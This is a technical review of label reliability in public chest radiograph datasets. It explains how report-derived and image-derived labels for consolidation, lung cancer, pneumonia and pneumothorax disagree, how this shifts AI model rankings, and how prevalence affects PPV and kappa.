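The model that fell from first to 13th for consolidation appears, from its scores, to be JFH, which its developers trained on CheXpert. Its AUROC was 0.90 against the image labels and 0.77 against the report labels, where the best model scored 0.81. The gap of 0.04 put JFH twelve places behind the leader because many models had similar scores. The confidence intervals of JFH and the leader overlap.

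Every model that beat JFH on the report labels had, unlike JFH, been trained further on about 13,000 Cambridge images, using labels that a program extracted from Cambridge reports. Those models may have learned when Cambridge radiologists tend to write "consolidation", which would help them much more on the report labels than on the image labels. If so, a ranking based on report labels partly measures how well a model has learned local reporting habits.

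High correlations across all 34 versions can hide changes in the ranking of the best ones, because weak models do badly against any set of labels. Among the vision-language models (trained on images paired with reports) that had received the extra Cambridge training, the two rankings for atelectasis correlated at only 0.21. The model that came first on both consultants' report labels was ninth on the image labels. A hospital choosing between these models for atelectasis could easily pick a different one depending on the labels. For effusion, it would probably shortlist the same few models with either set. MRM came first on the average of all four findings whichever labels were used.

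The ranking of the models on MIMIC-CXR also depended on whether the labels came from the findings section or the impression, even though the same radiologist had labeled both.

### Is the image label the truth?

Jain and colleagues call the panel's majority vote the "image ground truth" and built a program, VisualCheXbert, to predict it from the text of the report. They couldn't afford to have radiologists label the images from hundreds of thousands of studies, so they trained the program to match the output of an image model instead. Its average F1 against the panel was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the CheXpert labeler and between 0.47 and 0.56 for the radiologist who had labeled the impressions.

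A program can beat a radiologist at predicting image labels from a report because it can guess what the report leaves out. In a simpler model that Jain and colleagues fitted to the radiologist's report labels, a positive label for effusion multiplied the odds of lung opacity on the image by 4.4. A positive label for atelectasis cut the odds of a support device to about a quarter, probably because radiologists rarely mention atelectasis in intensive care patients, who often have devices. These associations hold on average but can't show whether a particular patient has the finding. Marking a common finding positive in every study can also produce a high F1 score. VisualCheXbert scored 0.73 for enlarged cardiomediastinum, but marking all 500 studies positive would have scored 0.67.

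Fytas and colleagues treat neither source as the truth. In their view, image labels record what a reader can see in the radiograph alone, and report labels record an interpretation meant to guide care. They recommend choosing between them for each finding and intended use. Their argument is convincing for the patient with decreasing edema, where both labels can be right, but less convincing for blanks. A radiologist who doesn't mention the heart hasn't given a clinical opinion that it is normal, so converting the blank to a negative label introduces an error.

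Rafferty and Rajan put more weight on extraction, since most of the reports they checked agreed with the expert rather than the label. The CheXpert study covered different errors, which may explain why replacing the labeler with a radiologist hardly improved agreement with the image there. The Edinburgh audit mostly covered false positives, including those for pneumonia and pneumothorax. Jain and colleagues averaged over eight common findings, excluding pneumonia and pneumothorax, and many of the disagreements they found were omissions.

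Olatunji and colleagues measured both steps, from image to report and from report to label, on the same studies and found large errors in each. For consolidation, the F1 was 0.45 between report and image, and 0.63 between the CheXpert labeler and radiologists reading the reports. For devices, the corresponding scores were 0.59 and 0.29, so the labeling step was worse. A better labeler would remove many of the false positives that come from reading a denied finding as present, but it could not extract a heart finding from a report that never mentions the heart.

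## Why is a lung cancer label so often wrong?

Neither dataset in the Edinburgh audit has a lung cancer category. Rafferty and Rajan took the "lung lesion" labels in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and renamed them "lung cancer". To match, they merged "nodule" and "mass" in ChestX-ray14 and used any PadChest label containing either word. The renamed label can produce both false positives and false negatives, because many lesions are not lung cancer and many lung cancers do not appear as a lesion on a radiograph.

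### What else a lesion can be

A spot or lump in the lung can have many causes besides a cancer that started there.

| Cause | What it is | What usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Granuloma | A small knot of immune cells, often left by an old infection | Calcium on CT, or no growth over time |
| Scar | Healed damage from infection, surgery or radiation | Earlier images that show the same shape |
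| Metastasis | Cancer that has spread from another organ | The patient's history and a biopsy |
| Treated tumor | What remains of a cancer after therapy | The patient's history and repeated scans |
| Round pneumonia | An infection that happens to form a ball | A repeat image after treatment |

These can look alike on a radiograph, which shows only the outline and density of a shadow. CT shows the inside of the lesion, follow-up images show whether it grows, and a biopsy shows what kind of cells it contains.

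*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often a suspicious shadow turns out to be cancer. The LungIMPACT trial covered 93,326 radiographs requested by UK family doctors. Expert radiologists reviewed most of the images on which an AI system and the original report disagreed. They recommended CT for suspected lung cancer on 672 images, and doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 232 of those cases (35%). Of the 1,649 images counted as showing a nodule, only 85 (5%) preceded a lung cancer diagnosis.

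Both percentages are probably somewhat low. The review left out images on which the AI and the report agreed, and these may include the most obvious cancers. Some patients also had only about five months of follow-up. Hospital datasets such as CheXpert probably include more cancer patients than family practice does. Even so, when an expert suspects cancer, the radiograph alone leaves a lot of doubt.

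### How the change of name lowers agreement

Suppose a program labels 20 images "lung lesion", and a radiologist sees a lesion on 14 of them. The radiologist thinks six of the 14 show lung cancer, two show metastases, four show granulomas and two show scars.

| Question | Images accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a lung lesion? | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Is there cancer in the lung, wherever it started? | 8 of 20 | 40% |
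| Is there lung cancer? | 6 of 20 | 30% |

Every row uses the same images, program and radiologist, but the new name cuts the acceptance rate by more than half.

The Edinburgh experts accepted 29% of the lung cancer labels across both datasets and 65% of the audit's pleural effusion labels. Renaming lesions as lung cancer could explain the whole gap. Suppose 65% of the original lesion labels were also correct. If the experts thought 44% of those real lesions were cancer, they would accept 29% of the lung cancer labels.

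This probably doesn't explain all the errors, because the CheXpert labeler also extracts lesions from reports less accurately than effusions. The audit can't separate the two causes because the experts weren't asked whether they saw a lesion of any kind. An expert who chose "No Finding" may have seen nothing, or an old granuloma that wasn't worth reporting.

The error comes from renaming the "lung lesion" label "lung cancer" after the text mining. Rafferty and Rajan attribute the poor result to the text mining itself, which they say may confuse lung cancer with metastases, treated lesions and masses that aren't tumors. But a program that labels a metastasis "lung lesion" has labeled it correctly. The renaming also affects their comparison with the original reports. If a report describes a harmless granuloma and the expert answers "No Finding", the report seems to support the expert against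 the dataset, even though the dataset's original label was right.

Oakden-Rayner judged the nodule and mass labels in ChestX-ray14 as nodule and mass, not as lung cancer, and confirmed a larger share than the Edinburgh experts did. This fits the idea that a label's name affects how often experts confirm it, but the images and readers also differed.

### Why lesions are hard to see

*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,707 radiographs from a hospital in Ankara with CT scans taken within two weeks. Radiologists found 783 nodules on the CT scans but judged only 195 of them (25%) visible on the radiographs, so even a reader who found every visible nodule would have missed three quarters of those on CT.

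Much of this comes from a rule that counted any nodule smaller than 6 mm as not visible. The rule covered 433 nodules, most of which would matter little to a patient. But 155 of the other 350 nodules (44%) were also not visible on radiographs.

Size accounts for 65 of those 155, which measured 1 cm or less. In an experiment with an artificial chest that Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues cite, radiologists found 82% of nodules at 10 mm, 66% at 8 mm and 14% at 5 mm. The remaining 90 nodules had other reasons:

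- 57 were in awkward places, such as behind the heart, at the top of the lung or near its center, where large blood vessels and airways overlap.
- 14 were behind bone or the diaphragm.
- 12 were too faint, because they only slightly increased the density of the lung.
- 7 overlapped with consolidation or atelectasis.

The radiologists already knew the CT results when they judged visibility, so in ordinary practice readers would probably miss more.

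Small lesions are even harder to see in public datasets. Rafferty and Rajan note that most contain images at much lower resolution than hospitals use, which can obscure nodules. If a radiograph covers an area 40 cm wide, a 6 mm nodule is about 15 pixels wide in an image 1,024 pixels across. Shrinking the image to 224 pixels, a common input size for AI models, reduces the nodule to about three pixels, and it may then look just like a blood vessel seen end-on.

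Readers viewing full-resolution images also disagree about nodules, with an alpha of only 0.18 between single readers in Duggan and colleagues' study. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026) describes a similar problem in a Japanese lung cancer screening program where two readers check each image. Among 1,847 examinations that the program had flagged as suspected cancer, the first readers had detected only 59.3% of the abnormalities.

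### Cancers missed on the first radiograph

The Edinburgh audit couldn't count cancers that the labels missed, but medical records can show how often this happens. In *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes*, Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues (2021) identified 2,129 lung cancer patients in Leeds whose family doctors had requested a chest radiograph in the year before diagnosis. They classified the report on each patient's first radiograph from that year.

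| What the first report described | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected lung cancer, or a need for urgent investigation | 1,383 | 65.0% |
| An abnormality needing less urgent follow-up, or pneumonia | 370 | 17.4% |
| An abnormality needing no follow-up | 230 | 10.8% |
| Nothing abnormal | 146 | 6.9% |

Bradley and colleagues count the first two rows as positive, which gives the radiograph a sensitivity of 82.3%. This measure is reasonable for a doctor, since a patient with suspected pneumonia may get a second image that reveals the cancer. In a dataset, however, a report of pneumonia produces a pneumonia label. Labels for suspected cancer taken from these reports would miss at least 35% of the patients, and 7% would probably be labeled "No Finding".

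Other estimates of sensitivity vary, partly because researchers define a positive radiograph differently. Dwyer-Hemmings and Fairhead (2021), in *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy*, combined five studies and got 81%. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of imaging techniques for early detection of intrathoracic cancers*, found sensitivities from 33.3% to 75.9%. In LungIMPACT, the report was normal for 86 (15%) of the 558 patients with lung cancer.

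Not all of these cancers were visible on the radiograph. In Leeds, the median time from radiograph to diagnosis was 204 days after a negative result and 43 days after a positive one, so some tumors may have been too small to see or may not have formed yet. In those cases, a negative label correctly describes the image but would be misleading about whether the patient had cancer.

### Lesions that only the report mentions

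Reports can also mention lesions that people looking at the image don't see. Of the 500 CheXpert test studies that Jain and colleagues compared, 12 were positive for a lung lesion only in the report, and two only in the image. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

As with effusion and edema, the likely explanation is that the reporting radiologists already knew about many of these lesions, perhaps from a CT scan. However, Jain and colleagues don't discuss the lesion disagreements. The image labels came from a majority vote, so one or two of the five panel members may also have seen some of the 12 lesions.

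If something similar happened in the Edinburgh audit, some of the rejected labels described real lesions. It probably didn't happen often, because the original reports rarely supported the dataset's label when the experts rejected it.

### Scoring AI against confirmed cancer

A dataset can avoid much of this confusion by taking its labels from CT or biopsy results instead of reports. The best-known example is JSRT, a Japanese dataset of 247 radiographs. CT confirmed a nodule in 154 cases, and 100 of these nodules were cancerous and 54 benign. Labeling every nodule as cancer would be wrong 35% of the time, although this isn't the rate among ordinary patients because the dataset's creators chose the cases. JSRT is far too small to train a modern AI model.

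Newer studies use patients' later diagnoses. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI system on radiographs from 1,282 patients in Greater Manchester with confirmed lung cancer. The system can detect 124 findings, so the researchers had to choose which should count as a warning of cancer. They estimated specificity, the share of patients without cancer whom the system doesn't flag, from 13,802 other radiographs by assuming that 1% of those patients had a detectable cancer.

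In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022), Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues tested CheXNet, a model trained on ChestX-ray14, on the 563 Munich emergency radiographs. Their reference standard was the majority vote of three radiologists, not confirmed by CT or biopsy.

| Study | What counted as a true positive | AI result |
|---|---|---|
| CheXNet's original test | A ChestX-ray14 nodule label | AUROC 0.780 |
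| Rudolph and colleagues | Any nodule that radiologists saw | AUROC 0.785 |
| Rudolph and colleagues | A nodule for which radiologists advised CT | AUROC 0.851 |
| Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues | A nodule on CT, also visible on the radiograph | Sensitivity 76.9% and 46.3% (two systems) |
| Woznitza and colleagues | A nodule in the expert review | Sensitivity 79%, specificity 78% |
| Woznitza and colleagues | Diagnosed lung cancer, with any abnormality flagged | Sensitivity 90% |
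| Bramley and colleagues | Diagnosed lung cancer that the report had noticed | Sensitivity 91% to 97%, specificity 90% to 63% |

AI seems to do better against confirmed cancer than against nodule labels in large part because of what counts as a detection. In the LungIMPACT row for cancer, the AI got credit for flagging any abnormality, even one unrelated to the tumor. Among the 387 cancers in the trial's expert-reviewed images, the AI flagged a nodule in 215 (56%) and an opacity in 354 (91%). The expert reviewers marked a nodule in only 85 and an opacity in 256, perhaps because the trial had no separate category for masses. A model that perfectly reproduced the reviewers' nodule labels would therefore miss most of these cancers.

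The Manchester results are high partly because Bramley and colleagues left out cancers that the original report had missed. Their team included employees of the companies that supplied the technology. Their preferred set of 32 findings had a sensitivity of 95.9%. If missed cancers had been as common as in Leeds and the AI had flagged none of them, that figure would have been about 79%. The real figure would probably be higher, since the AI in LungIMPACT flagged something in 53 of the 86 cancers with normal reports.

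Grigore and colleagues describe a test with a less favorable result. Researchers ran a Samsung nodule detector on 5,722 radiographs requested by family doctors, and it performed poorly when compared with cancer diagnoses made by a team of specialists. It detected only nodules, whereas the Manchester system could use many kinds of finding.

The choice of findings affects the results even when the AI and the images stay the same. With 18 findings counted as warnings, the Manchester system detected 90.8% of the cancers with a specificity of 90.0%. With 41, it detected 97.3%, but its specificity fell to 62.7%. Even with the preferred 32, only about one in 23 flagged patients would have had lung cancer.

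## Why is pneumonia hard to label from a radiograph?

Pneumonia is hard to label because the diagnosis depends on the patient's symptoms and test results as well as the image. According to *Ten Issues for Updating in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, doctors diagnose it when an image shows a new infiltrate (a pale area where something has filled or thickened the lung tissue) and the patient has acute signs of a lung infection. A single radiograph can't show whether the infiltrate is new or whether the patient has a fever. It shows only that part of the lung is denser than normal, and edema, atelectasis, bleeding or aspiration (inhaled food or stomach contents) could also cause that.

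Doctors don't share one definition of pneumonia, even when they have the full patient record. Claessens, Duval and the ESCAPED study group reviewed clinical trials of pneumonia and found entry criteria so varied that they had to sort them into groups.

### One image, several labels

In this invented example, a frontal radiograph shows a hazy pale patch at the bottom of the right lung. Only the information given to the reader changes.

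| What the reader knows | Reasonable label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Only the image | Lung opacity | The patch could have several causes |
| Last week's image was clear, and a side view shows no loss of lung volume | Consolidation | Something has probably filled the air spaces, but its nature is unknown |
| The same, plus three days of fever, cough and a high white cell count | Pneumonia | Infection is the best explanation |
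| Known heart failure, swollen ankles and no fever | Edema | Leaked fluid is more likely |
| Abdominal surgery yesterday and shallow breathing since | Atelectasis | Part of the lung has probably collapsed |

The first three labels are compatible under the CheXpert hierarchy. But benchmarks score each category separately, so a reader who cautiously marks only "lung opacity" is scored as wrong on pneumonia.

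Labeling every opacity as pneumonia would often be wrong. Rudolph and colleagues' tests of CheXNet included 166 critically ill patients who had opacities at the base of the lungs and a CT scan within 90 minutes of the radiograph. Only 52 of them (31%) had pneumonia on CT, while 103 (62%) had a pleural effusion.

### How often the radiograph misleads

In the ESCAPED study (*Early Chest CT-Scan to Assist Diagnosis and Guide Treatment Decision*, 2015), Claessens, Debray and colleagues performed CT scans on 319 adults with suspected pneumonia at four Paris emergency departments. Eligible patients had at least one general symptom, such as chills, and at least one chest symptom, such as a cough.

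The radiograph showed an infiltrate in 188 patients, and CT ruled out pneumonia in 56 of them (30%). CT also showed an infiltrate in 40 patients whose radiographs had none. If a dataset labeled every infiltrate on these radiographs as pneumonia, the PPV would be at most 70%. If all 40 infiltrates seen only on CT were pneumonia, the labels would also miss about 23% of cases. *Ten Issues* reports that patients whose pneumonia appears only on CT have similar pathogens and outcomes to other pneumonia patients, so the missed cases aren't necessarily mild.

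Wesley Self and colleagues found much worse results in 3,423 emergency patients with acute heart or lung symptoms. The radiograph reports identified only 43.5% of the patients with an opacity on CT, and only 26.9% of the positive reports were right (figures given in *Accuracy of Lung Ultrasonography versus Chest Radiography*). Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, give the specificity of those reports as 93.0%.

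The low PPV is largely due to low prevalence. The three percentages together imply that only about 6% of Self's patients had an opacity on CT. If half had one, just as half the patients in the Paris study had pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 86%. A pneumonia label is therefore less trustworthy in a dataset of mixed patients than in one of patients with suspected pneumonia, even if the radiologists are equally skilled.

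Three other studies used different patients and reference standards. *Comparing Sensitivity of Ultrasonography and Plain Chest Radiography in Detection of Pneumonia* includes only patients whose CT showed pneumonia, so it can't measure false positives. In *Diagnostic performance of chest X-ray for the diagnosis of community acquired pneumonia*, three physicians reviewed each case against fixed criteria. *The yield of chest X-ray or ultra-low-dose chest-CT in emergency department patients* covers patients with a suspected lung infection but no respiratory symptoms, and uses the diagnosis on day 28 as its reference standard.

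| Study | Patients | Reference standard | Cases missed | Positive readings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claessens, Debray and colleagues | 319 | CT | About 23% | 30% |
| Self and colleagues | 3,423 | Opacity on CT | 57% | 73% |
| *Comparing Sensitivity* | 280 | CT | 17% | – |
| *Diagnostic performance* (radiologist's reading) | 121 | Physicians' review | 31% | 26% |
| *The yield of chest X-ray* | 111 | Day-28 diagnosis | 4 of 8 | 6 of 10 |

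Some studies underestimate the accuracy of radiographs because they sample patients who had CT, which doctors often order when the radiograph is unclear. *Diagnostic accuracy of lung ultrasonography combined with procalcitonin* acknowledges this problem in its own sample. The Paris study largely avoided it by enrolling patients based on their symptoms and performing CT regardless of what the radiograph showed.

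In the physicians' review study, the treating doctor and the radiologist found about the same share of the pneumonias (71% and 69%), but the treating doctor raised fewer false alarms (specificity of 86% versus 78%). With only 121 patients, chance could explain this gap, but we would also expect it if examining the patient helps. The two agreed on 71% of the radiographs, with a kappa of only 0.43.

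CT doesn't settle the diagnosis either. In the day-28 study, a separate group of patients had low-dose CT, which detected 13 of 14 pneumonias. But 11 of the 24 patients with pneumonia on CT did not have it according to the final diagnosis. The Paris study therefore had a committee of three specialists make the final diagnosis using the scans, the discharge summary and a follow-up call on day 28. The committee confirmed pneumonia in 163 of the 319 patients.

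*Impact of emergency physician experience on decision-making* (Le Bel, Pelaccia and colleagues) compared the treating doctors' ratings with the committee's on a four-step scale from "excluded" to "definite". Even after the doctors had seen the CT results, kappa was only 0.46 for those with up to ten years of experience and 0.20 for those with more. This kappa counted "probable" against "definite" as a full disagreement, so it may exaggerate how much the doctors and the committee differed. *Computed tomography scan contribution to the diagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia* (Garin, Marti and colleagues, 2019) concludes that an initial diagnosis of pneumonia has limited value for predicting whether the patient has it.

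### Reading rules for childhood pneumonia

Vaccine trials need to count pneumonia the same way across countries, so the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote a standard for reading children's radiographs. It replaces the diagnosis with a description of what must be visible. The main criterion is a dense or fluffy opacity at least as wide as one rib and the space next to it. A pleural effusion also counts if it accompanies an infiltrate. The WHO did not intend the standard for treating patients.

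Two large studies measured how consistently trained readers apply the pneumonia label. Ominde, Sande and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards*, studied children at a hospital in Kilifi, Kenya. McCollum, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study*, recruited mostly outpatients in the rural district of Sylhet. The row on second readers comes from their published counts and kappas.

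| | Kenya | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 2,716 | 9,723 |
| Children | Under 12, in hospital with severe pneumonia | 3 to 35 months old, with suspected pneumonia |
| First two readers | The same radiologist and medical officer throughout | Two of eight physicians, chosen at random |
| Who settled disagreements | Three radiologists in Oxford | A third reader, then an expert if needed |
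| Percent agreement | 89% | 79% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| When one reader marked pneumonia, the other did too | About 75% | About 49% |
| Final share positive | 23% | 21% |

McCollum and colleagues suggest that low prevalence lowered their kappa, and they report an adjusted kappa of 0.57. The adjustment sets chance agreement at 50%, so it equals twice the percent agreement minus one. The same formula gives 0.78 for Kenya, so prevalence doesn't explain the gap between the studies. The Kenyan children were sicker, and their opacities may have been easier to see. One Bangladeshi reader also agreed with the others only 54% of the time, and the team removed that reader from the panel in January 2016.

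Every child in the Kenyan study met a clinical definition of severe pneumonia based on signs such as cough and labored breathing, but 70% of the radiographs showed no consolidation, infiltrate or effusion under the standard. Some of these children probably had another illness, since the clinical definition is broad, and others may have had pneumonia that didn't show on the radiograph. Labels based on the clinical definition would have been positive for all these images.

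The rules work much better for obvious opacities than for faint ones. The WHO standard puts smaller or patchier shadows in a category called "other infiltrate", for which kappa in Kenya was 0.19. When the same readers reread some of the images, one reader's kappa against their own earlier answers for this category was only 0.11. Kappa was higher for the combined pneumonia category than for either of its parts, consolidation (0.61) and effusion (0.43). Ominde and colleagues think this is because the readers sometimes saw the same abnormality but named it differently.

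Readers still have to use judgment when applying written rules. In Bangladesh, even when both readers had marked pneumonia, their agreement on whether the opacity met the size rule was barely better than chance (kappa 0.16). The standard also counts the collapse of a whole lobe as consolidation if it produces a dense opacity, so a positive result doesn't always mean infection.

The procedure for settling disagreements also changed the number of cases. Partway through the Bangladeshi study, the team decided to have an expert recheck all images that the third reader had called negative, including earlier ones. Positives rose from 16.6% to 21.3%. The expert didn't recheck the third reader's positive calls, so this step could only add positives. In PERCH, a study of childhood pneumonia in seven countries, adding a second arbitrator changed the final conclusion for 27.5% of the images.

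### From "pneumonia" to "pneumonia-like opacity"

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) similarly changed the question for its Pneumonia Detection Challenge, the Kaggle contest whose labels Cohen and colleagues used. Radiologists re-read about 30,000 ChestX-ray14 images and drew boxes around lung opacities suggestive of pneumonia. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022) compared these labels with the original NIH ones to build NoisyCXR, a dataset for testing ways to correct bad labels.

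| Original NIH label | New label: pneumonia-like opacity | New label: none | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 367 | 441 | 45% |
| Consolidation or infiltration, but not pneumonia | 3,988 | 8,551 | 32% |
| Other diseases only | 1,101 | 5,567 | 17% |
| No Finding | 556 | 6,113 | 8% |
| Total | 6,012 | 20,672 | 23% |

The radiologists confirmed fewer than half of the old pneumonia labels. The mismatch was larger among the images in which they saw a pneumonia-like opacity, since only 367 of those 6,012 images (6%) had originally been labeled pneumonia. These counts give an F1 of 0.11, close to the 0.10 that Cohen and colleagues found. Two thirds of the new positives had originally been labeled consolidation or infiltration, so the opacity had often been labeled, but not as pneumonia.

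Bernhardt and colleagues report that about 12.6% of the labels in NoisyCXR are wrong, but this isn't the error rate of the NIH labels, because they added some of the errors deliberately. They couldn't tell whether "consolidation" or "infiltration" should count as pneumonia-like, so for images with those labels they used the RSNA label 90% of the time and reversed it for the rest. This created about 1,254 of the dataset's 3,352 errors. The mismatch would be 40% if all those images counted as pneumonia-like and 23% if none did.

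The new target should be more repeatable, as descriptive labels were in the Copenhagen test, because readers don't have to infer an infection from an image alone. But to apply "suggestive of pneumonia," a reader still has to decide whether a patch looks more like infection than collapse or leaked fluid, so the label is probably less repeatable than "lung opacity" would be.

The new label leaves out the diagnosis, which a doctor needs when deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics. A model could match the RSNA labels perfectly and still flag many patients who have edema or bleeding, or call the radiograph clear when a patient's pneumonia is visible only on CT. The contest's name makes this easy to overlook, because a high score in "pneumonia detection" measures how well a model finds a certain kind of shadow.

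### Images that models can't learn

Some pneumonia labels are doubtful because the image doesn't contain enough information to check them. Dakka, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Automated detection of poor-quality data*, searched for such images in a public set of 5,856 children's radiographs, each labeled "pneumonia" or "normal". They trained AI models on the set and flagged images the models could not learn to classify correctly. They flagged about 200 images as too uninformative to classify and none as mislabeled.

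An independent radiologist then read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged images without seeing the labels or knowing which images were flagged. Kappa between the radiologist and the original labels was about 0.65 for unflagged images and 0.05 for flagged ones. If the flagged images had been clear but wrongly labeled, the radiologist would have consistently contradicted the labels, making kappa negative. A value near zero fits images that are too ambiguous to call, although a mixture of right and wrong labels on clear images could also produce it. Having several radiologists read the same images could have distinguished these explanations, but the study used only one.

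The kappa of 0.65 also comes from a fairly easy task. The dataset contains only pneumonia and normal images, so the radiologist never had to tell pneumonia from edema or atelectasis.

Bernhardt and colleagues used a related method to decide which NoisyCXR labels to recheck first. In a simulation, it needed about a third as many new readings as random selection to make 90% of the labels correct. It also made mistakes that a radiologist had to catch, such as flagging a correct label because the model confused nodules with pneumonia-like opacities.

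### AI tests against CT

The 2026 studies that compare AI with CT mostly test for opacities instead of pneumonia. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* covers 478 emergency patients in Seoul with fever or respiratory symptoms. CT showed consolidation or ground-glass opacity (a fainter haze) in 257 of them.

| Who or what wrote the report | Sensitivity for lung opacity | Specificity |
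|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 61% | 85% |
| AIRead | 78% | 71% |
| MedGemma | 77% | 48% |
| MAIRA-2 | 51% | 83% |
| MedVersa | 39% | 87% |
| Lingshu | 16% | 89% |

AIRead, a commercial system whose developer employs one of the study's authors, found 44 more opacities than the radiologists but raised 32 more false alarms. The radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, so some of their misses may be opacities they saw but didn't mention.

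Damar and Yaman tested another commercial system on 920 emergency patients in Türkiye. They grouped pneumonia and bruised lung under one target, consolidation, although 30% of the patients had come in with injuries. The system could therefore be credited with a correct detection without distinguishing an infection from a bruise. They also counted CT findings as positive when they were described only as "possible".

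In Ankara, Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues merged edema, atelectasis and consolidation into "airspace disease" because one of their two AI systems didn't separate them. They judged 38% of these abnormalities seen on CT to be invisible on the radiograph, and most of those were small areas of atelectasis. For opacities and consolidations alone, their figures imply that about 13% were invisible. This is lower than the miss rates in the studies of radiograph readings, probably because the Ankara radiologists already knew from CT where to look.

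CheXNet gives separate scores for pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration. Rudolph and colleagues tested which score best identified the patients whose CT showed pneumonia, among the 166 with opacities at the base of the lungs. They also tested the three scores on the 563 Munich emergency radiographs, using radiologists' suspicion of pneumonia as the reference.

| CheXNet score | AUROC, upright patients, radiologists' reading | AUROC, patients lying down, CT |
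|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.876 | 0.801 |
| Consolidation | 0.873 | 0.673 |
| Infiltration | 0.737 | 0.825 |

The infiltration score was the worst of the three in the first test and the best in the second, although the paper's abstract reverses this. On the patients with CT, it did slightly better than two radiologists reading together (0.782), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Rudolph and colleagues attribute the change in the infiltration score to the patients' position. The reference standard and the mix of patients also changed between the tests, so the results can't show which change mattered most.

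## Why does pneumothorax score high in some agreement studies and low in others?

Pneumothorax scores high when researchers count every image on which two sources agree, and low when they count only the positive labels, mainly because it is rare. Two readers easily agree that most patients don't have a pneumothorax, but they often disagree about which patients do.

The catalog entry by Irvin and colleagues reports percent agreement above 90% for both pneumothorax and support devices in the CheXpert test annotations, which Abdalla and Fine analyzed. Yet the Edinburgh experts accepted only 20% to 40% of the positive pneumothorax labels they checked. The CheXpert readers all looked at images, while the Edinburgh experts checked labels derived from reports. But both figures could be right even if both studies had made the same kind of comparison.

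Percent agreement of 90% means little for a rare finding. If two readers each mark a pneumothorax on 5% of the images, but never on the same image, they still agree on 90% of the images because neither marked one there. Support devices are much more common, and the CheXpert panel saw them in 261 of 500 studies. Two readers marking them at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so 90% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8.

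### How PPV depends on prevalence

The PPV of a label depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence of the finding. Take 10,000 images, of which 2% show a pneumothorax, and a label with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Of the 200 images with a pneumothorax, 180 get a positive label. Of the 9,800 without one, 3%, or 294, also get a positive label. Only 180 of the 474 positive labels are right, for a PPV of 38%. In general:

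PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

The second part of the denominator is the share of all images with a false positive label. When a finding is rare, nearly all images lack it, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false positives than true positives. The table repeats the calculation with a prevalence of 30%.

| | 2% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
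|---|---|---|
| Correct positive labels | 180 | 2,700 |
| False positive labels | 294 | 210 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 300 |
| Correct negative labels | 9,506 | 6,790 |
| PPV | 38% | 93% |
| Percent agreement | 96.9% | 94.9% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 93.4% | 58.4% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on positives | 0.53 | 0.91 |

The label has the same sensitivity and specificity in both columns. Percent agreement is slightly higher in the first column, where most of the positive labels are wrong.

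Even when a labeler is very accurate, many of its positive labels can be false if pneumothorax is rare. *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) describes a program that extracted pneumothorax labels with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 99.1%. At a prevalence of 2%, 31% of its positive labels would be false.

Pneumothorax prevalence varies widely between settings. *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities* counts 15 pneumothoraces on 6,006 radiographs from respiratory outpatients. *Can Deep Learning Reliably Recognize Abnormality Patterns on Chest X-rays?* (2023) counts 8 on 947 radiographs from a month of ordinary practice. By contrast, *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* uses 420 ChestX-ray14 images, chosen so that each finding was labeled positive on at least 50. The next table shows the PPV of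 a reader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity in each setting.

| Setting | Prevalence of pneumothorax | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory outpatients | 0.25% | 7% |
| A month of ordinary practice | 0.8% | 20% |
| Test set with 50 cases added on purpose, if the labels are right | 12% | 80% |

Choosing images by their labels doesn't raise the PPV of those labels. Pneumothorax labels made up a sixth of the Edinburgh sample, but the labeler had produced them by processing every report in the dataset, and most of those reports were about patients without a pneumothorax. The acceptance rates therefore reflect how rare pneumothorax is in the full dataset. In contrast, a new reader or model tested on a set with many added pneumothorax cases will have a higher PPV there than in an ordinary clinic.

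### Kappa and agreement on positives

Kappa is meant to correct for chance agreement, but it also changes with prevalence. At 2% prevalence, chance alone produces 93.4% agreement, which leaves 6.6 points between chance and perfect agreement. The label disagrees with the truth on 3.1% of images, almost half of that gap. At 30% prevalence, it disagrees on more images (5.1%), but the gap is 41.6 points, so the disagreements take up only about an eighth of it. Equally careful labeling can therefore produce a kappa of 0.52 for pneumothorax and 0.88 for a common finding.

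Setting chance agreement at 50%, as McCollum et al. and Li et al. did, doesn't solve this. The adjusted kappa for the label above is 0.94 at 2% prevalence and 0.90 at 30%, so it hides the false positives just as percent agreement does.

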